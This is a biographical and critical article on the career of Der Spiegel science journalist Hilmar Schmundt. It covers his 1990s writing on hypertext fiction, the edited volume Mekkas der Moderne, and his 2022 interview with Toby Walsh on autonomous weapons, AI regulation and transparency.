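# The career of Hilmar Schmundt, science and technology journalist at Der Spiegel

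## Education, first publications and the route to Der Spiegel

Hilmar Schmundt is a German journalist and author who writes about science and technology for Der Spiegel, a weekly news magazine based in Hamburg. His subjects have ranged from hypertext novels, in the 1990s, to artificial intelligence. The books he has worked on include *Mekkas der Moderne* ("Meccas of Modernity"), a volume on the pilgrimage sites of science that he edited with Vec and Westphal in 2010. Before joining Der Spiegel, he studied literature, worked at a Berlin city magazine and helped run a festival for electronic writing.

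### The magazine

Der Spiegel began under the British occupation after the Second World War. Hildegard Neef, a young interpreter for British officers, made the first dummy with scissors and glue in the spring of 1946, as Schuler (2026) recounts in *Augstein und die Frauen*. A trial issue titled *Diese Woche* ("This Week") followed that October, already with the red border on its cover. In 1947 Rudolf Augstein, aged 23, took over as editor and publisher and renamed the magazine Der Spiegel ("The Mirror"), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rudolf Augstein, 79; Der Spiegel Founder and Chief Editorialist*.

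Its standing owes a good deal to a fight with the state. In 1962 police moved against the magazine after it had printed an article on the readiness of the West German army. The staff got the next issue out by using other printing methods, public anger forced the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, from office, and Augstein spent 104 days in detention on accusations that came to nothing. IPI, the International Press Institute, which tells the story in these terms, put sales at more than a million copies a week. (It wrote that some time after Augstein's death in 2002, so the number is a guide to the magazine's reach in its strongest decades and not to its sales now.)

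The newsroom is divided into desks (*Ressorts*), which each cover one field, such as culture or science and technology. Most people on a desk are editors (*Redakteure*), which at a German publication means staff journalists who usually both write and edit. The editor-in-chief runs the whole magazine. Susanne Beyer's career covers most of the magazine's ranks. The short biography on Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Susanne Beyer* page lists 18 years as a culture editor, a period as deputy head of that desk, four years as deputy editor-in-chief, and her current title of "author". A desk head can also have a second role, as with the journalist who leads the Germany desk and coordinates the magazine's investigations, according to a speaker's biography on the conference site Sched.

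The byline, the author's name printed with an article, is an outsider's main evidence of what a journalist has done. It is good evidence when an article has one author but weaker when it has five, because nobody outside the newsroom can tell who wrote which part.

The Spiegel interview (*SPIEGEL-Gespräch*) needs to be read with more care. In this long question-and-answer format, the journalist often argues against the guest to test a claim, and both sides come prepared. The best-known example is the magazine's conversation with the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Hachmeister's *Heideggers Testament* devotes one chapter to the preparation and research for that interview and another to the participants' strategies. The journalist may believe an objection or may raise it only to find out whether the guest has an answer, and the printed text looks the same either way.

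### Freiburg, Amherst, Berlin

The most detailed account of Schmundt's education is a biographical note below his panel statement, Schmundt (1997), *Literature, Journalism, and the Telematic Society 2*. The panel was on online journalism, at the 1997 International Symposium on Electronic Art (ISEA97). According to the note, he had studied literature, journalism and geography in Freiburg im Breisgau, at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, and at the John F. Kennedy Institute in Berlin, a centre for North American studies. The letters M.A. follow his name, but the note does not give the subject of the degree, the university that awarded it, the years he studied or how long he stayed in Amherst.

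The speaker's note gives more detail about his work at the time. He was an editor at *Zitty*, a Berlin city magazine, and wrote for three weeklies, *Die Zeit*, *Die Woche* and *Die Wochenzeitung*. Speakers usually supply such notes themselves, so this one is decent evidence for the posts he held in 1997. It doesn't show when he took them up or how often he wrote for the weeklies.

The rest of his work at the time was in electronic literature. He and Stephan Porombka organised Softmoderne, an annual festival in Berlin devoted to it. The festival was in its third year in 1997, so it must have started around 1995. He also co-edited its electronic magazine, whose full title, according to another copy of the note in the ISEA archive, was *Softmoderne Online—Elektrobriefe, die neueste Literatur betreffend*, or "electric letters concerning the newest literature". The title plays on the name of a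 famous critical journal that Lessing and his friends published in the eighteenth century, which German readers would have recognised.

In these circles, what counted as "newest" was a matter of some principle. Via Regia's *Texte aus der Softmoderne*, an essay about reading in digital space, argues that literature on the internet has little in common with internet literature. Faust and Effi Briest remain the same books whether a shop sells them or a telephone line delivers them as a ZIP file. Internet literature had to be something that could not be printed on paper.

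### Hypertext fiction and "Strom, Spannung, Widerstand"

Hypertext fiction, which people read by choosing links, seemed to meet this demand. The writer divides the text into short, linked units, often called lexias, and each reader takes a different path through them. The standard example is Michael Joyce's *afternoon, a story* of 1987. It has 539 lexias and more than 900 links but would fill only about 100 printed pages, according to *Beispiel 1*, a German text on the novel. Many lexias are only a word or a few words long. Some links are conditional and appear only on a return visit to a lexia, or only when the reader arrives from a particular direction, so the choices may change when a reader goes back. The story has no last page. Joyce wrote in the work itself that closure is a suspect quality in any fiction, and readers stop when the story no longer moves forward, when it starts to repeat,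 or when they have had enough.

Schmundt's essay on such novels, "Strom, Spannung, Widerstand", appeared in *Hyperkultur*, a collection on literature and the computer age. The book dates from the mid-1990s, and from no earlier than May 1995, because its introduction cites a newspaper article from that month. The essay's title means "current, voltage, resistance", the three quantities in Ohm's law, but in German *Spannung* also means suspense and *Widerstand* can also mean political resistance.

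The essay's argument starts with the German Romantics. Mayer and Schneck, who summarise it in the introduction to *Hyperkultur*, recall that Novalis thought the books of his day, closed works by one author on one subject, could not capture an open and changing reality. He sketched a plan for what Friedrich Schlegel called the absolute book, but nobody ever wrote it. Networked computers made the plan look feasible for the first time, so Schmundt treats the Romantics as forerunners of digital culture. The poet William Dickey takes the opposite view in the same volume. He regards Romantic poetry as suspicious of technology and contrasts his own computer-assisted writing with it.

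Schmundt then turns to the Romantic idea of the *Gesamtkunstwerk*, a total work of art that fuses several arts. He connects it with the multimedia hyperfictions of his time, which put text, image and sound on a single screen.

The essay centres on the "technological sublime", a term that writers on American culture use for the awe people once felt before mountains and waterfalls and later transferred to railways, bridges and power stations. Schmundt argues that this awe had regained its strength in the literary experiments of the digital scene. He then uses several hyperfiction novels to show what goes wrong when their writers adopt the idea naively.

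His alternative is resistance, the third word of the title. In Mayer and Schneck's account, it can be a theme in the hyperfictions or in discussions on the networks. It can also be a programme of using the new technology in anarchic or subversive ways that its makers did not intend.

The summary is a page long at most and does not explain what harm the awe does. Elsewhere in their introduction, though, the two editors make complaints that point to a plausible answer. They write that the friendly graphical interface makes people forget that somebody has programmed the machine, and that the line between programmers and mere users repeats an old division of power. A novel that invites its readers to marvel at the computer would make it easier to forget the programmer. "Resistance" would then mainly be a way of reminding readers that somebody programmed the machine. This reading is an inference,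 and the editors do not attribute it to Schmundt.

Other contributors had different doubts. Ruth Nestvold examined the popular claim that hypertext merges reader and author, and distinguished the text's apparent openness from the hidden control its author still needs. Christoph Schirmer thought that hypertext in many respects fell short of what Gertrude Stein and the Surrealists had already tried on paper. Schmundt's objection concerns the form's novelty less than the mood in which people received it.

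He returned to the Romantic connection in an essay on cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction about hackers and computer networks. "Modems, Mythen, Neuromantik" discusses William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* and Norman Ohler's *Die Quotenmaschine*, and its subtitle describes cyberpunk as creating an inventory of archetypes for the digital age. *Neuromantik* is German for neo-Romanticism (*Neu-romantik*), but divided as *Neuro-mantik* it suggests Gibson's title.

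### "Where are the Hyper-Nonfictions?"

Schmundt's 1997 statement for the ISEA97 panel, "Where are the Hyper-Nonfictions?", builds on a question from Mark Bernstein, an American publisher of hypertexts, who had asked a conference in 1990 where the hypertexts were. The hypertexts that followed were novels. Schmundt observed that journalists adopt new tools early, and asked why his fellow journalists had produced nothing comparable.

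Some journalism on the internet was called Way New Journalism, a term coined by the American reporter Joshua Quittner. Schmundt's examples of online journalism include multimedia coverage of an ascent of Mount Everest, an interactive guide to the place where police arrested Mumia Abu-Jamal, and interactive stock-market charts. None of these told a story the way the hyperfictions did, and he found no writer of hypertext reportage comparable to Joan Didion or Norman Mailer.

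His first explanation is that enthusiasm for technology can blind people to language, the basic ingredient of journalism. (The essay in *Hyperkultur* had made a similar complaint about novelists.) He noticed that the style guide of the magazine *Wired* told writers to drop the inverted pyramid, the news writer's rule of putting the most important facts first, and to exaggerate if it helped. To him this sounded much like the New Journalism of the 1960s, with its first-person reporters, dialogue and sound effects. The 1960s also had a youth culture and a cheap new way of printing, which together had produced thousands of small magazines.

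In his account, those magazines left little behind, but Tom Wolfe's manifesto *The New Journalism* lasted. It presented literary reporters as the rescuers of realism, the tradition of Flaubert and Zola, from the literary critics. Reporters then went back to realist storytelling, while academic writers, following Michael Joyce's *afternoon*, used hypertext to put into practice the postmodern aesthetics that Wolfe had attacked. As a result, the people who could write reportage and the people who could build hypertexts split into two camps that grew further apart.

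Schmundt thought that the Way New Journalism was bringing the camps together again, but only in tone. Quittner, Neal Stephenson, Douglas Rushkoff and Gary Wolf published on the net without using a hypertext structure. He then offered a second, quite different explanation, that the spatial words used about hypertext might describe how it really works. The non-fiction hypertexts he considered successful were visual and each centred on a distinct place: Pedro Meyer's *I Photograph to Remember*, the CD-ROM of Art Spiegelman's comic *Maus*, and the New York Times's interactive photo reportage from Bosnia. Hyper-nonfiction may therefore be a matter of pictures and maps rather than literature or journalism.

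Schmundt does not choose between the two explanations, though they lead to different predictions. One gifted reporter with the right software could have ended a feud between camps, but talent would not have helped if the problem lay in the form. His evidence for the second explanation is thin, since he names only three works, and a photographer, a cartoonist and a photo desk were always likely to produce something visual. He introduces the idea with a "maybe" and claims only that the absence of such works is worth studying.

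### The move to Der Spiegel

Most online publications wrote mainly about the net itself, and one question before the panel was whether the net needed critics on paper more than another e-zine. Schmundt himself went on to work in print. The public biographies omit the year he joined Der Spiegel.

Schmundt appears to have begun working for Der Spiegel sometime between 1997 and late 2010. The 1997 note names *Zitty*, the three weeklies and the festival's e-zine but not Der Spiegel. A speaker might leave out an occasional freelance article, but he would hardly leave out a job at the country's best-known news magazine. By late 2010, Anne Hardy was calling him a "Spiegel-Autor" in *Sehnsuchtsorte der Wissenschaft* (2010), her review of *Mekkas der Moderne* for Forschung Frankfurt, Goethe University's research magazine. This doesn't establish what his post was, because "author" can be a title at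 Der Spiegel, as it is for Beyer, but in ordinary German a *Spiegel-Autor* is anyone who writes for the magazine, with or without a staff contract.

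## Technology reporting, the American fellowship and the books

Schmundt's best-documented project of these years is *Mekkas der Moderne*, a book he edited outside Der Spiegel. Anne Hardy's 2010 review for Forschung Frankfurt mentions neither his desk at the magazine nor any article he had written for it. The other biographical sources give no sequence of posts and don't single out any of his articles on computing, the internet or digital reading.

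### The reported fellowship

Schmundt reportedly held a science-journalism fellowship in the United States, but the programme, year and project remain untraced. Such fellowships pay for working journalists to study or do research at a university or laboratory, and their length varies widely. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts runs one that lasted six days in September 2014 (WHOI, 2014). At the Marine Biological Laboratory (MBL), in the same town, journalists collect samples, analyse them and present the results, and a 2012 participant quoted by MBL spent ten days there. The Knight programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lasts an academic year. Schmundt's fellowship could therefore have taken him away from the newsroom for days or for months.

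The Marine Biological Laboratory is an unlikely candidate because Schmundt is not on its published list of fellows, which runs from 1986 to 2025, with no class for 2020. He is also missing from Knight Science Journalism @MIT's *Class of 2000* and *Class of 2013*, but those are only two classes of a long-running programme, so they rule out very little. Johann Grolle, another Spiegel journalist, went to Woods Hole in 2014, as WHOI announced.

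### *Mekkas der Moderne*

The book began as a kind of parlour game in which scientists, writers and journalists argued by e-mail, on Skype and in internet forums about whether the modern world still had real places of pilgrimage. The more arguments they listed against such places, the more experiences they remembered that would not "fit through data lines", a phrase Forschung Frankfurt quotes from the book. The Berlin festival scene of the 1990s, by contrast, had been interested in literature that could not be printed on paper.

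The result, which Schmundt and colleagues published with Böhlau in 2010, has 422 pages. Its subtitle is *Pilgerstätten der Wissensgesellschaft*, "pilgrimage sites of the knowledge society". With 76 authors, that leaves between five and six pages for each of them. The historian Simone M. Müller's contribution is typical in this respect: Müller (2010), in *Die lange Leitung*, takes up six pages. (The title means "the long line", but Germans also say that someone slow on the uptake has a long line.)

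People in different fields would choose different pilgrimage sites. Hardy imagines a mathematician choosing Oberwolfach, the research institute in the Black Forest, a scholar of German literature choosing Goethe's house in Weimar, and an aircraft engineer choosing Cape Canaveral. Some of the book's sites are of this kind, such as the library of Alexandria and the Galápagos Islands. Others are places where science is presented to society or its honours are awarded, including the Panthéon in Paris, the room in Stockholm where the Nobel committee deliberates, and the editorial office of the journal *Nature*. Hardy connects these choices with the writers and journalists among the book's authors. The book also includes Sigmund Freud's couch, Google, and the online virtual world Second Life.

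Google and Second Life are odd entries, given how the book came about. If a modern Mecca is a place whose experiences can't be sent over data lines, a virtual world should be the first to be excluded, because people can reach it only over data lines. One could argue that people also form strong attachments to places on a screen, but then the original arguments against physical pilgrimage sites look rather better than the editors' phrase suggests. Hardy lists the virtual places without mentioning this problem.

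Readers can follow cross-references between chapters, take one of several thematic routes, or choose a spot on the world map inside the cover, where Hardy found each place marked with its chapter number. The printed book comes close to the hyper-nonfiction that Schmundt had asked about in 1997. It also fits his guess that the form depended on places, since it consists almost entirely of them.

The resemblance may be an accident, since guidebooks had maps and cross-references long before hypertext, and Schmundt was one of three editors. The book also avoids the hardest part of his old question. Short, self-contained chapters lose little when read in any order, but it is much less clear that a long piece of reportage, which has to build up its characters and argument, could be read that way.

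### The Matterhorn and the other chapters

Schmundt's own chapter mixes an account of climbing the Matterhorn with passages of history. Hardy reads it as an image of humanity's hubris in continuing to believe that its inventiveness can defeat the forces of nature.

She gives the chapter only two sentences and quotes nothing from it, so the moral may be more hers than his. Hubris is also one of the main themes of her review. She returns to it when describing the journalist Felix Grigat's chapter on Albert Schweitzer's jungle hospital in Gabon. In her account, Grigat treats Schweitzer's retreat there as a break with the hubris of a knowledge society that leaves ethical thinking to commissions and experts.

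Still, Hardy's reading fits Schmundt's essay in *Hyperkultur*, which criticizes naive awe at technology. If she is right about the chapter, Schmundt applied the same suspicion to the mountains, where that awe began.

Several other chapters are also fairly irreverent, despite the book's title. One is about the "Pantheon of Brains" in Moscow, now closed, where researchers once studied the brains of Stalin and other members of the Russian elite to demonstrate the superiority of socialism. Another is about Samoa and the anthropologist Margaret Mead. Mead was convinced that social surroundings do most to shape a person, and in Hardy's account this conviction influenced how she designed and interpreted her fieldwork. Her *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), which described adolescence there as a time of relaxed first sexual experiences, became a bestseller. For a long time hardly anyone listened to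 the Samoans who doubted it.

The Moscow and Samoa chapters are about researchers who found what they had hoped to find. Others focus sympathetically on the people being studied or treated. The writer David Wagner describes being both a patient and a research object at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. When a nurse takes his pulse, she holds his arm as if it were her own and "has all the access rights", a joke borrowed from computing. Hardy finds the cryonics chapter even sadder. It is about an Arizona firm that keeps its customers' corpses in freezers until there is a cure for whatever killed them.

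Hardy then asks where all this is leading, and whether scientists still have time to think about it when administration and overwork are suffocating them at the universities. She also asks what part science journalists play, since they wrote a substantial share of the book. That question applies to Schmundt more directly than to most of the contributors, because he was a journalist and had helped choose the book's contents. Hardy suggests that the solution may lie in exchanges like the one that produced the book. This friendly answer is perhaps natural for someone who worked in science communication at Goethe University, but she doesn't explain how more conversation between scientists and journalists would reduce the scientists' paperwork or keep the journalists from sharing the scientists' enthusiasms.

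The people who put the book together had met on Skype. The last place in it is the "pole of inaccessibility", a spot without exact coordinates where neither mobile phones nor the internet works. Hardy counts it among the most important places for modern people, because there they can still feel in control of their lives and able to pause.

### Two unconfirmed titles

Two other books may be Schmundt's, though neither is confirmed: *Hightech-Märchen* ("High-Tech Fairy Tales"), reportedly published by Argon around 2002, and *Gutenbergs neue Galaxis* ("Gutenberg's New Galaxy"), an e-book from about 2013.

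## Reporting on artificial intelligence up to 2026

Schmundt interviewed the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh for Der Spiegel in *Perhaps Even More Dangerous Than Nuclear Bombs?*, mainly about weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI). The interview is the main evidence of his reporting on AI. He has very probably written other pieces on the subject, but neither the interview nor the biographical sources show when he began covering it or how often he returned to it.

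The conversation dates from 2022. Two online copies omit the day of publication, but in his first question Schmundt describes Iranian drones as something Russia might soon use in Ukraine, and Russia was using them by that autumn. The conversation therefore almost certainly took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

Intervention, a Nigerian website, reprinted the whole text in English. The credit line names Schmundt alone. The novelist Arnon Grunberg quoted long extracts in *List*, a post on his blog, and also named Schmundt as the interviewer. Both copies misspell "algorithms" as "algoriths". The error was probably in the magazine's own English version, so the reprint looks faithful.

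Walsh is chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales and a strong advocate of limits on AI, according to a biography from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The reprint credits Der Spiegel with calling him the "rock star" of Australia's digital revolution, a label that World Geostrategic Insights' *Toby Walsh* traces to the newspaper *The Australian*. Schmundt put fourteen questions or prompts to him. The first eight are about weapons, and the other six are mostly about whether people can trust and control AI in general.

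### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each one. Schmundt first asked whether drones like those in Ukraine could become autonomous. Walsh thought it was only a matter of time and gave the example of the POM-3, a Russian anti-personnel mine that detects footsteps, jumps into the air and explodes at a height of one metre. Russia had announced that AI software would enable the mine to recognise and spare Russian soldiers. Walsh criticised the mine in an essay and was then put on a list of people barred from entering Russia.

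Schmundt should have asked Walsh a follow-up question about the Russian announcement, but he moved on to the world's air forces. If the mine detects only footsteps, its software would have to tell two armies apart by how their soldiers walk, although both carry similar loads in similar boots. World Geostrategic Insights instead describes the Russian claim as being about telling soldiers from civilians, and credits Walsh with debunking it. In the interview, Walsh reports the announcement without explaining why the software wouldn't work, so a reader could conclude that it does.

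Schmundt brought up the "loyal wingman", a semi-autonomous jet drone that the Australian air force was testing with Boeing as an escort for bomber pilots. Walsh called the name a euphemism and listed other projects. The Americans had a robotic tank called Atlas and a robotic warship, Sea Hunter, that had sailed from Hawaii to California on its own. China was developing AI-controlled missiles, and Russia wanted an unmanned submarine, Poseidon, that could carry nuclear weapons. Walsh said he could think of nothing more terrifying than a submarine on which a computer program, instead of a captain, decides whether to start a nuclear war. His examples do not fully support that fear, because a vessel can steer itself across an ocean while people on land keep the decision to fire, and he offered no evidence that Russia meant to give that decision away.

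Schmundt bluntly asked whether these weren't horror scenarios that don't come true in the end. Walsh replied that many countries can't build a nuclear bomb because it takes outstanding physicists, fissile material and a lot of money. An autonomous weapon, Walsh said, may need only a conventional weapon of the kind any small warlord owns, computer chips and some 3D-printed parts.

That is a good reason to expect such weapons to spread, but a weaker one for calling them more dangerous than nuclear bombs, because a converted drone can't destroy a city. Walsh himself qualified the claim with "perhaps", and the headline has a question mark.

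Schmundt questioned the same weak point, asking whether home-made weapons, or a few Atlas tanks and Sea Hunters, would really decide a war. Walsh said he didn't know, and turned from the weapons' strength to their speed. A hypersonic missile flies at many times the speed of sound and leaves defenders little time to rule out a false alarm. If both sides let computers respond, each system reacts to the other, and a malfunction could grow into what Walsh called a "flash war" before anyone has checked what happened.

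Schmundt then raised his best objection of the interview, that semi-autonomous weapons might also save lives, since Phalanx, an American system that defends warships against missiles, responds much faster than a human could. Walsh agreed that this was a good thing against a hypersonic weapon and that AI causes fewer problems in defence, though he worried that the software might mistake a passenger jet for a missile. His concession is in tension with the danger of a flash war, because automation could start a war by accident when a very fast missile leaves no time to think, which is also when a ship's crew needs automation most. Schmundt could have followed up on this, but he turned to the question of responsibility.

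On the question of who is responsible when a robot commits a war crime, Schmundt recalled that the European Parliament had discussed giving some machines a special legal status as persons in 2017. Walsh replied that companies are already legal persons in some countries, and that this often doesn't help much against white-collar crime. He didn't say whom a court should hold responsible instead.

*Forget the "killing machine"* (2026), an essay from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, offers a fuller answer, though it is mostly about banks and online platforms. Developers train a system, managers introduce it, and other people review its output or use it, so responsibility shifts among them but never disappears. On this view, making the machine a legal person would mainly help the humans avoid blame.

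Walsh was more cautious when Schmundt asked him in 2022 whether offensive killer robots were already in use. He said there was a lot of speculation, but Turkey appeared to have sent a drone called Kargu, with facial recognition software, to hunt people on the Syrian border. He expected such drones to suit dictatorships even if they worked badly, because a swarm of them would terrify a population. In March 2026, HIIG wrote that armed forces mainly used AI to speed up decisions, analyse intelligence and plan operations, but accepted that AI-guided drones over Ukraine were also real. Walsh's expectation was therefore less far-fetched than the phrase "killer robots" makes it sound.

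Schmundt's final question about weapons, probably the hardest for Walsh, was whether outlawing AI weapons was still realistic. Walsh's book *Machines Behaving Badly* proposes a counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By Walsh's own account, however, AI weapons need no rare material, so inspectors would have nothing like uranium to count. He based his case on stigma and the precedent of earlier weapons bans. States outlawed poison gas after its widespread use in the First World War. Blinding lasers have almost never appeared on battlefields since a United Nations protocol against them took effect in 1998. Walsh admitted that the ban on anti-personnel mines works less well, but it had still led to the destruction of at least 40 million mines.

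His best example is the ban on blinding lasers, which has held even though civilian lasers are about as common as computer chips. But stigma works on governments that care about their reputation, and it seems unlikely to stop the small warlord mentioned earlier in the conversation. Since 2014, states have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the same UN convention that covers blinding lasers. According to HIIG, 156 states voted in December 2025 for a UN resolution that calls for the responsible use of such weapons but does not outlaw them.

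### Trust, rules and the off switch

Schmundt then challenged Walsh over his earlier book *It's Alive*, which had predicted a glorious future for AI only four years before, and asked what had changed his mind. "Reality happened!" Walsh said. He blamed targeted election advertising for "hacking" people's brains into voting for Donald Trump or Brexit, often against their own interests. Both votes took place in 2016, before the book came out. Walsh said the extent of the problem had become clear only gradually, which is a fair defence, but Schmundt could have pressed him harder on the dates.

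Walsh was fairly hopeful about regulation. Schmundt asked about a European Union directive on "Trusted AI", presumably the proposal that became the AI Act in 2024. Walsh thought the EU was leading the way, and that its market was big enough to make global companies adapt their products to its rules. He had doubts about how vigorously anyone would enforce those rules.

Schmundt pressed Walsh on transparency, a disputed part of those rules. Machine-learning software picks up patterns from examples and stores them as a mass of numbers, so its developers may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. This is why people call AI a black box. Schmundt asked whether AI could really be transparent or was always partly a black box by definition. Walsh considered transparency overrated, saying that he couldn't follow his doctor's decisions in detail but trusted the institutions that monitor her.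 Schmundt then asked how anyone can make sure that an AI follows the rules without knowing its code in detail.

Walsh didn't really answer. He called it a tricky problem that also arises with companies, which join tens of thousands of moderately intelligent employees into a collective that can build an iPhone, something no single person could do. Doctors have passed exams and can lose their licences, but his comparison leaves open what an equivalent of a medical board would inspect in an AI.

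Black boxes were still a problem four years later. HIIG counts opaque decision-making among the well-documented problems of AI and notes that some systems develop patterns that even their developers can't fully explain. The essay suggests building systems that stop and refer a case to a person when the data are too thin or the case is too complex. An inspector could then test for this behavior from the outside, without reading the code.

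Schmundt then asked, perhaps with deliberate naivety, whether people could just pull the plug on an AI system that misbehaves. "No way!" said Walsh. He said the global economy would collapse without the banking system's computers, and that air traffic control and power plants were just as dependent on computers. He expected AI to deepen this dependence, and concluded that people can only try to keep AI's values in line with society's.

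Walsh's argument is weaker than it sounds. Schmundt had asked about one misbehaving system, and a bank can usually stop one faulty program without shutting down global finance. Walsh would have a better case if AI were so entangled with everything else that nobody could remove it separately, but he didn't argue that it was.

Schmundt ended the interview by crediting Walsh with correctly predicting a fatal self-driving car accident a year before it happened, and asked what he predicted for the next five years, to 2027. Schmundt probably meant the accident in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Walsh expected scandals over facial recognition, and named Clearview AI, an American company that had collected millions of photos without the consent of the people in them. He also expected deepfakes, which are pictures and films manipulated with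 AI, to decide an election, trigger a war, or both within a few years.

### Schmundt's own position

Little of this shows what Schmundt thinks about AI. In the interview he asserts only factual background: Ukraine relied heavily on Turkish drones from the start, Phalanx is faster than a human, and the European Parliament discussed legal status for machines. He raises all his objections as questions. Some, such as those about horror scenarios and the off switch, imply that Walsh is too alarmed. Others, about whether a ban is realistic and whether AI can ever be transparent, imply that he is too hopeful. The objections make much more sense as tests of whatever Walsh had just said than as a set of beliefs, since it would be rather odd to think both that the threat of AI weapons is overblown and that they are impossible to outlaw.

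In the 1990s, Schmundt complained under his own name about naive enthusiasm for technology. The interview with Walsh, who had lost his enthusiasm for AI, does not show who chose him as a guest or why, so the choice cannot be attributed to Schmundt's earlier views. No known signed comment, book or talk by Schmundt sets out a view on AI risk or regulation.

### Reactions

The only traceable reaction to the interview is from Grunberg, who discussed Walsh's claims. He found the prediction about deepfakes plausible. He wrote that swarms of killer drones would make terror easier, first for states and then for the groups that fight them, because arms races never end.

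His extracts keep the question about pulling the plug but leave out Schmundt's other attempts to calm things down, including those about horror scenarios and Phalanx. They also omit Walsh's examples of bans that worked. As a result, the interview seems much grimmer on the blog than it does in full.

Der Spiegel's coverage of AI drew sharper criticism in 2026, though over an article that Schmundt didn't write. HIIG's essay criticizes "Die Todesmaschine" ("The Death Machine"), a cover story by Book, Pfister and Rosenbach that called the rise of AI as dangerous as the invention of the atomic bomb. The essay objects that the story lumps together chatbots, drones, combat jets and robots, and treats machines as if they acted by themselves, although people build and deploy them. It also faults the story for ignoring the automated systems that already influence who gets a loan or a job.

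Parts of HIIG's criticism of the cover story would also apply to the Walsh interview. It includes the same nuclear comparison, and Schmundt himself uses the phrase "killer robots". But the complaint about neglecting the diplomacy over autonomous weapons would not apply, because Schmundt asked directly about a ban and who bears responsibility.

Later in 2026, *Der Spiegel* covered a danger that Schmundt and Walsh had not discussed. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, reported on researchers who are building AI that improves itself and could surpass humans intellectually within a short time. "Foom" is slang for such a sudden leap. The worries in the 2022 interview were how people would use AI, in weapons, election advertising and faked pictures, and what might happen when it malfunctioned.
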